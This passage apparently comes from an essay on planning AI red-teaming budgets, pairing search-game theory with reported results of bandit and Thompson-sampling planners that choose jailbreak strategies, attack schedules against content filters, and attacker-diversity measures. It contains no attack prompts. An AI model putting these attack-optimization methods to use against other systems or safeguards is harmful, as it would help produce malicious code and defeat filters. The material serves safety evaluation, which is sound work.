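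The team won't know these percentages in advance, but it can estimate the chance that the next test will expose a new flaw. The method, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers, divides the number of flaws seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 200 tests have exposed 30 different flaws, 12 of them only once, the next test has about a 6% chance of exposing a new one. This estimate is rough. Bubeck and colleagues use an error bound that holds for any distribution, and for 200 tests it is 36 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

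When sources overlap, always choosing the one most likely to produce something new can lead to fewer finds overall. In an example by Bubeck and colleagues, source 1 always produces item A. Source 2 produces A or B with probability 40% each and otherwise nothing, and source 3 does the same with A and C. With two draws, a greedy searcher uses source 1 and then source 2, and finds 1.4 different items on average. Using sources 2 and 3 finds 1.44. A red team faces the same problem when several attacks can expose the same flaw.

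### What adaptive planners do with their budget

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) tested bandit planners for a competition in which teams tried to make AI coding assistants produce malicious code or explanations. Each attacking team had a limited number of conversations with each opponent. In one experiment, the researchers divided conversations with a small open model, LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, among ten categories of malicious code. A UCB planner chose the attack strategy throughout, and a second planner chose the category. The baseline for the second planner was round-robin, which goes through the categories in turn, like the equal-looks plan.

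| Category planner | Success rate | Largest share of conversations for one category |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 84% | 10.3% |
| UCB | 85% | 11.6% |
| Thompson sampling | 86.5% | 26.8% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 87.5% | 24.2% |

The gains are small. If each planner had 200 conversations, as in the paper's other comparisons, epsilon-greedy succeeded in only seven more than round-robin, which could easily be chance. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy also concentrated on different categories. Each used about a quarter of its conversations on its own top category and only about a tenth on the other's. Since both were tested against the same model, this suggests that early luck had some influence on where they concentrated.

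Adaptation helped much more when the options differed more. In another experiment, the planners chose among seven attack strategies. The first 200 conversations used round-robin to gather information, and only the next 200 counted toward the results. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, round-robin succeeded 29% of the time and Thompson sampling 70.5%. On the other two models, where round-robin already succeeded about 80% of the time, no planner improved on it by more than 7.5 percentage points.

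Higher success rates came with less variety. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures variety with the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly chosen finds belong to different categories. For the strategies that succeeded against the small LLaMA model, the index was about 85% with round-robin, 81% with UCB, 56% with Thompson sampling and 44% with epsilon-greedy. Thompson sampling never used two of the seven strategies in its last 200 conversations, although one of them had succeeded in 25 of 28 round-robin conversations. Horal and colleagues warn that such concentration can reduce coverage. They chose UCB for strategies but epsilon-greedy for categories, where UCB had stayed close to an equal split.

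A much larger experiment shows how much the number of successes can differ from the number of different finds. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, combined harmful requests with tactics from large public collections, giving trillions of possible combinations. A small neural network predicted which combinations would work, and a version of Thompson sampling chose among 500 random candidates in each trial. They compared random combination with two settings of this method, a cautious one that explored more and an aggressive one. The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B.

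| Method | Successes | Different requests among them | Different tactics among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 |
| Cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

The aggressive setting had almost three times as many successes as the cautious one and used twice as many different tactics, but its successes involved fewer different requests. Which setting found more therefore depends on whether the team treats requests or tactics as the locations it searches.

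Training an attacking model on its own successes can narrow a search in the same way. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only for succeeding and measured how much its attacks on the same topic differed. After 12 training iterations against a fixed defender, this variety had fallen to about half its original level. When the defender was also learning, variety was still at 89% at the same point, but this only delayed the narrowing. Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward, but with some caution because each condition had only one run.

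### A limit of five attempts

A team may also want just one success on each of many requests, within a few attempts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this aim with a fixed library of 30 attacks. A scheduler orders the attacks for each harmful request, and testing stops at the first success or after five attempts. The objective is to maximize the chance of at least one success, as in the search game with a deadline, but here no opponent chooses which attack will succeed to make the search harder.

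The paper compares four policies. The simplest orders attacks by their past success rates on other requests. The second also uses a language model to judge which attacks suit the request and the target model. The third is Thompson sampling, which starts from the past rates and updates them after each request. The fourth combines past rates, the language model's judgement and feedback from earlier requests. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. Its last column shows the results with a filter that detects harmful content, the defence that changed the results most.

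| Policy | First attempt | Within five attempts | Within five, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 36% | 77% | 19% |
| Language model's ranking | 39% | 79% | 28% |
| Thompson sampling | 43.2% | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| Language model's ranking with feedback | 44% | 79.8% | 34.6% |

Without a defence, the choice of policy hardly matters within five attempts. A good order mostly makes the first success come sooner. The ranking is also expensive, using about 11,900 tokens per request compared with about 3,400 for the attacks themselves, although roughly 90% of its input tokens were cached and therefore cheaper.

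The filter made past success rates unreliable. The attack with the best record fell out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. A scheduler that relied on the old order succeeded on 19% of requests, while the policy with both a language model and feedback reached 34.6%. Past rates are still useful when conditions haven't changed. Without them, in the tests without a defence, random ordering succeeded on 19% of requests within five attempts, and Thompson sampling on 64%.

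The scheduler uses this feedback only between requests. It fixes the order of attacks for each request before the first attempt, so a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one on the same request. But a failure is useful information, because similar attacks tend to fail together. Suppose attacks A and B work on the same half of requests, while attack C works on 30% of requests, independently of A. Trying A and then B succeeds 50% of the time, while trying A and then C succeeds 65% of the time. Ranking by past success rates alone would put B ahead of C. The language model is instructed to include a variety of attacks near the top of the list, which partly corrects for this.

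Exploration needs enough attempts to help. In the tests by Ziakas and colleagues, UCB chose among ten arms, each an attack style. With one attempt per request, this succeeded against GPT-4o on 29.8% of requests, compared with 48.2% for a competing method that didn't adapt to the target. With ten attempts, it succeeded on 93.3%, compared with 82.4%. The tests counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so the rates probably include some harmless answers.

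### Search games with several targets

Search theorists have also studied hiders with more than one target. Lidbetter describes a game in which the hider puts k targets in different locations, looks never miss, and the searcher wants to find all k as quickly as possible. The solution uses sums of products of search times. Let S₁ be the sum of the search times, S₂ the sum of the products for every pair of locations, S₃ the same for every set of three, and so on. The hider's best strategy is to choose each set of k locations with probability proportional to the product of their search times. With t(B) for the total time to search every location, the value of the game is

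V = t(B) − S(k+1)/S(k).

The formula comes from counting the time the searcher saves. Searching everything takes t(B) hours, but the searcher can skip a location if all the targets were in earlier ones. The probability of this is the sum of the products for all sets of k earlier locations, divided by S(k). The average saving from a location is its search time multiplied by this probability. Adding up these savings over all locations counts the product for every set of k + 1 locations once, because each set has one location that comes last in the search order. The total saving is therefore S(k+1)/S(k), whatever order the searcher uses.

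With search times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, t(B) and S₁ are both 7. S₂ is 1×2 + 1×4 + 2×4 = 14, and S₃ is 1×2×4 = 8. Finding one target takes 7 − 14/7 = 5 hours on average, and finding both of two targets takes 7 − 8/14, or about 6.43 hours. The second target adds only 1.43 hours because the searcher has usually covered most of the locations before finding the first.

A searcher who needs only one of the two targets should search differently. Lidbetter lists the general problem of finding some of the targets as open, but this small case is easy. At least one target must be in location 1 or 2, so the searcher never needs to open location 3, the location that matters most when there is only one target. The best plan is to start at location 1 with probability 1/3 and at location 2 with probability 2/3, and to open the other if the first is empty. This takes at most 7/3, or about 2.33, hours on average.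 The hider can guarantee the same average by always putting one target in location 3 and putting the other in location 2 with probability 2/3 and in location 1 otherwise.

This relies on the targets being in different locations. If the hider could put both in one place, the searcher would have to plan for a single target again, and the average would go back to 5 hours. In *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations*, Lidbetter and Lin (2017) analyse games in which targets can share a location and each look finds only one. After finding a target, the searcher has to decide whether to look again in the same place. If the locations take 1, 2 and 4 hours to search, then by Lidbetter and Lin's formula the hider can make finding both targets take at least 8.86 hours on average, compared with 6.43 when the targets have to be apart.

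Lidbetter and Lin also consider targets that no adversary has hidden. They suggest judging a searcher by how much more they spend than someone who knew where the targets were. In their example, five objects are all in a box that costs $10 to open, and another box costs $1. A searcher who opens the expensive box five times has made no mistake, because someone who knew where the objects were would also pay $50. Judging by extra cost may be fairer for flaws left by chance, since nobody put them in a slow location on purpose.

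None of these solutions allows for looks that miss a target, but the running example gives an idea of the effect when there is a deadline and time is divisible. Suppose two of the three locations each contain one flaw. With the worst-case split, the team finds each flaw 63% of the time, and so finds both 40% of the time. Spending 3.3, 16.4 and 32.3 hours on locations 1, 2 and 3 instead raises the chance of finding both to at least 45%, whichever two locations they are in. This split does better because the team needs both flaws, and the same amount of extra time raises the chance of finding a flaw more at an easy location than at location 3.

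### When it pays to learn during the search

Against Lidbetter's optimal hider, a searcher with several targets to find gains nothing by using each result to plan the next look. Suppose two targets are in the three locations and the searcher opens location 1 first. If it is empty, the targets must be in the other two, and the searcher has to open both. If it contains a target, the other target is in location 2 with probability 1/3 and location 3 with probability 2/3. The result has changed the probabilities, but both orders still take the same time on average: 2 + (2/3) × 4 = 4.67 more hours if the searcher opens location 2 first, and 4 + (1/3) × 2 = 4.67 if the searcher opens location 3 first.

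The same is true for any number of locations and targets. Whatever the searcher has found so far, the remaining targets are where an optimal hider would put them if the game restarted with the remaining locations. The hider also gains nothing from moving targets during the search, as long as the searcher can adapt too. If only the hider can adapt, the search generally takes longer.

This result requires a known number of targets, looks that never miss and a hider who leaves no useful pattern. Even when looks can miss, if a team knows that each location has at most one flaw and finds the one at location 2 early, it can spend the rest of that location's hours elsewhere.

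Adapting the search to earlier findings also helps when flaws are correlated. Suppose there are four locations that each take an hour to search, and two flaws that are either in locations 1 and 2 or in locations 3 and 4, with equal probability. The best fixed order takes 3 hours on average to find both. A searcher who opens location 1 first can go to location 2 if location 1 has a flaw, and to locations 3 and 4 if it doesn't. This takes 2 hours in the first case and 3 in the second, or 2.5 on average. If all six pairs of locations were equally likely, finding both flaws would take 3.33 hours on average, and adapting wouldn't help.

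Flaws in language models appear to be correlated. Tava compared attacks by whether the most similar attack in the previous iteration had succeeded. When it had, the new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This was true even against the fixed defender, so changes to the defender can't explain it. Zymet and colleagues found a similar connection between models. A planner that had learned only from attacking Mistral-7B succeeded against Llama-3-70B in 25.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for random combination. A team that tests a new model can therefore learn something from the flaws of other models.

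A searcher who doesn't know how many flaws there are has another reason to learn during the search. If three places take 1, 2 and 4 hours to search, the searcher has to spend all 7 hours to be sure of finding every flaw. Early results can also show which areas have more flaws. Suppose a team has ten one-hour tests and two topics, each with many subtopics. Half the subtopics are flawed in one topic and a tenth in the other, but the team doesn't know which topic is which. Ten tests on a topic chosen in advance find three flaws on average. If the team instead tests one subtopic, then spends the other nine tests on the same topic if it found a flaw and on the other topic if it didn't, the average rises to 3.7.

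However, a team that spends more time where it has already found flaws is easy to mislead. Someone who wanted to protect a flaw in location 3 could plant an obvious one in location 1. If the team responded by spending 50 of its 52 hours at location 1, it would have at most a 5% chance of finding the flaw in location 3.

### Which aim suits which evaluator

An evaluator who advises on whether a model is safe to release should usually plan for one hidden flaw. A single severe flaw could be enough to stop a launch, and a long list of easy finds is weak evidence about whether one exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when the team has limited access or resources. The worst-case split at least gives the evaluator a single detection probability that holds wherever the flaw is. That figure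 is useful in a safety case, an argument for deployment that combines several sources of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) separates the question of how much weight each source deserves from the question of whether the combined evidence justifies deployment.

A developer who will use the results to repair the model needs to find many different flaws. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that successful attacks become training data, so a search that keeps returning to what worked limits what the model can learn to resist. It recommends reporting coverage of attack techniques alongside the success rate. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated red team by how many unique, confirmed vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time and how many of six threat categories they cover. For this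 kind of developer, the number of flaws found only once is a better guide to when to stop searching than the success rate.

A team that only has to show that a safeguard can fail should start with whatever is most likely to work and stop at the first success. The best choice of tool can also depend on whether the team needs one flaw or many. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into a test system in 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so it would be more useful for finding many ways in.

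Someone who wants to compare models should decide in advance how to divide the tests among attacks. In the RedTWIZ experiments, the same seven strategies succeeded against the same model 29% or 70.5% of the time, depending on the planner. An adaptive planner's success rate depends on the planner as well as the model, and two models it tested would have faced different mixtures of attacks.

Many teams have more than one of these aims and can divide their budget among them. In the running example, a team could spend 26 hours on the worst-case split and let a bandit planner direct the other 26. The first half guarantees a 39% chance of finding a flaw, whichever location it is in. If the planner soon settled on location 1, the team could expect about 14 successes in all, compared with 26 if it spent all 52 hours there. The team should set aside the hours for the worst-case split before it sees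 any results, because early successes will make location 3 look like a waste of time.
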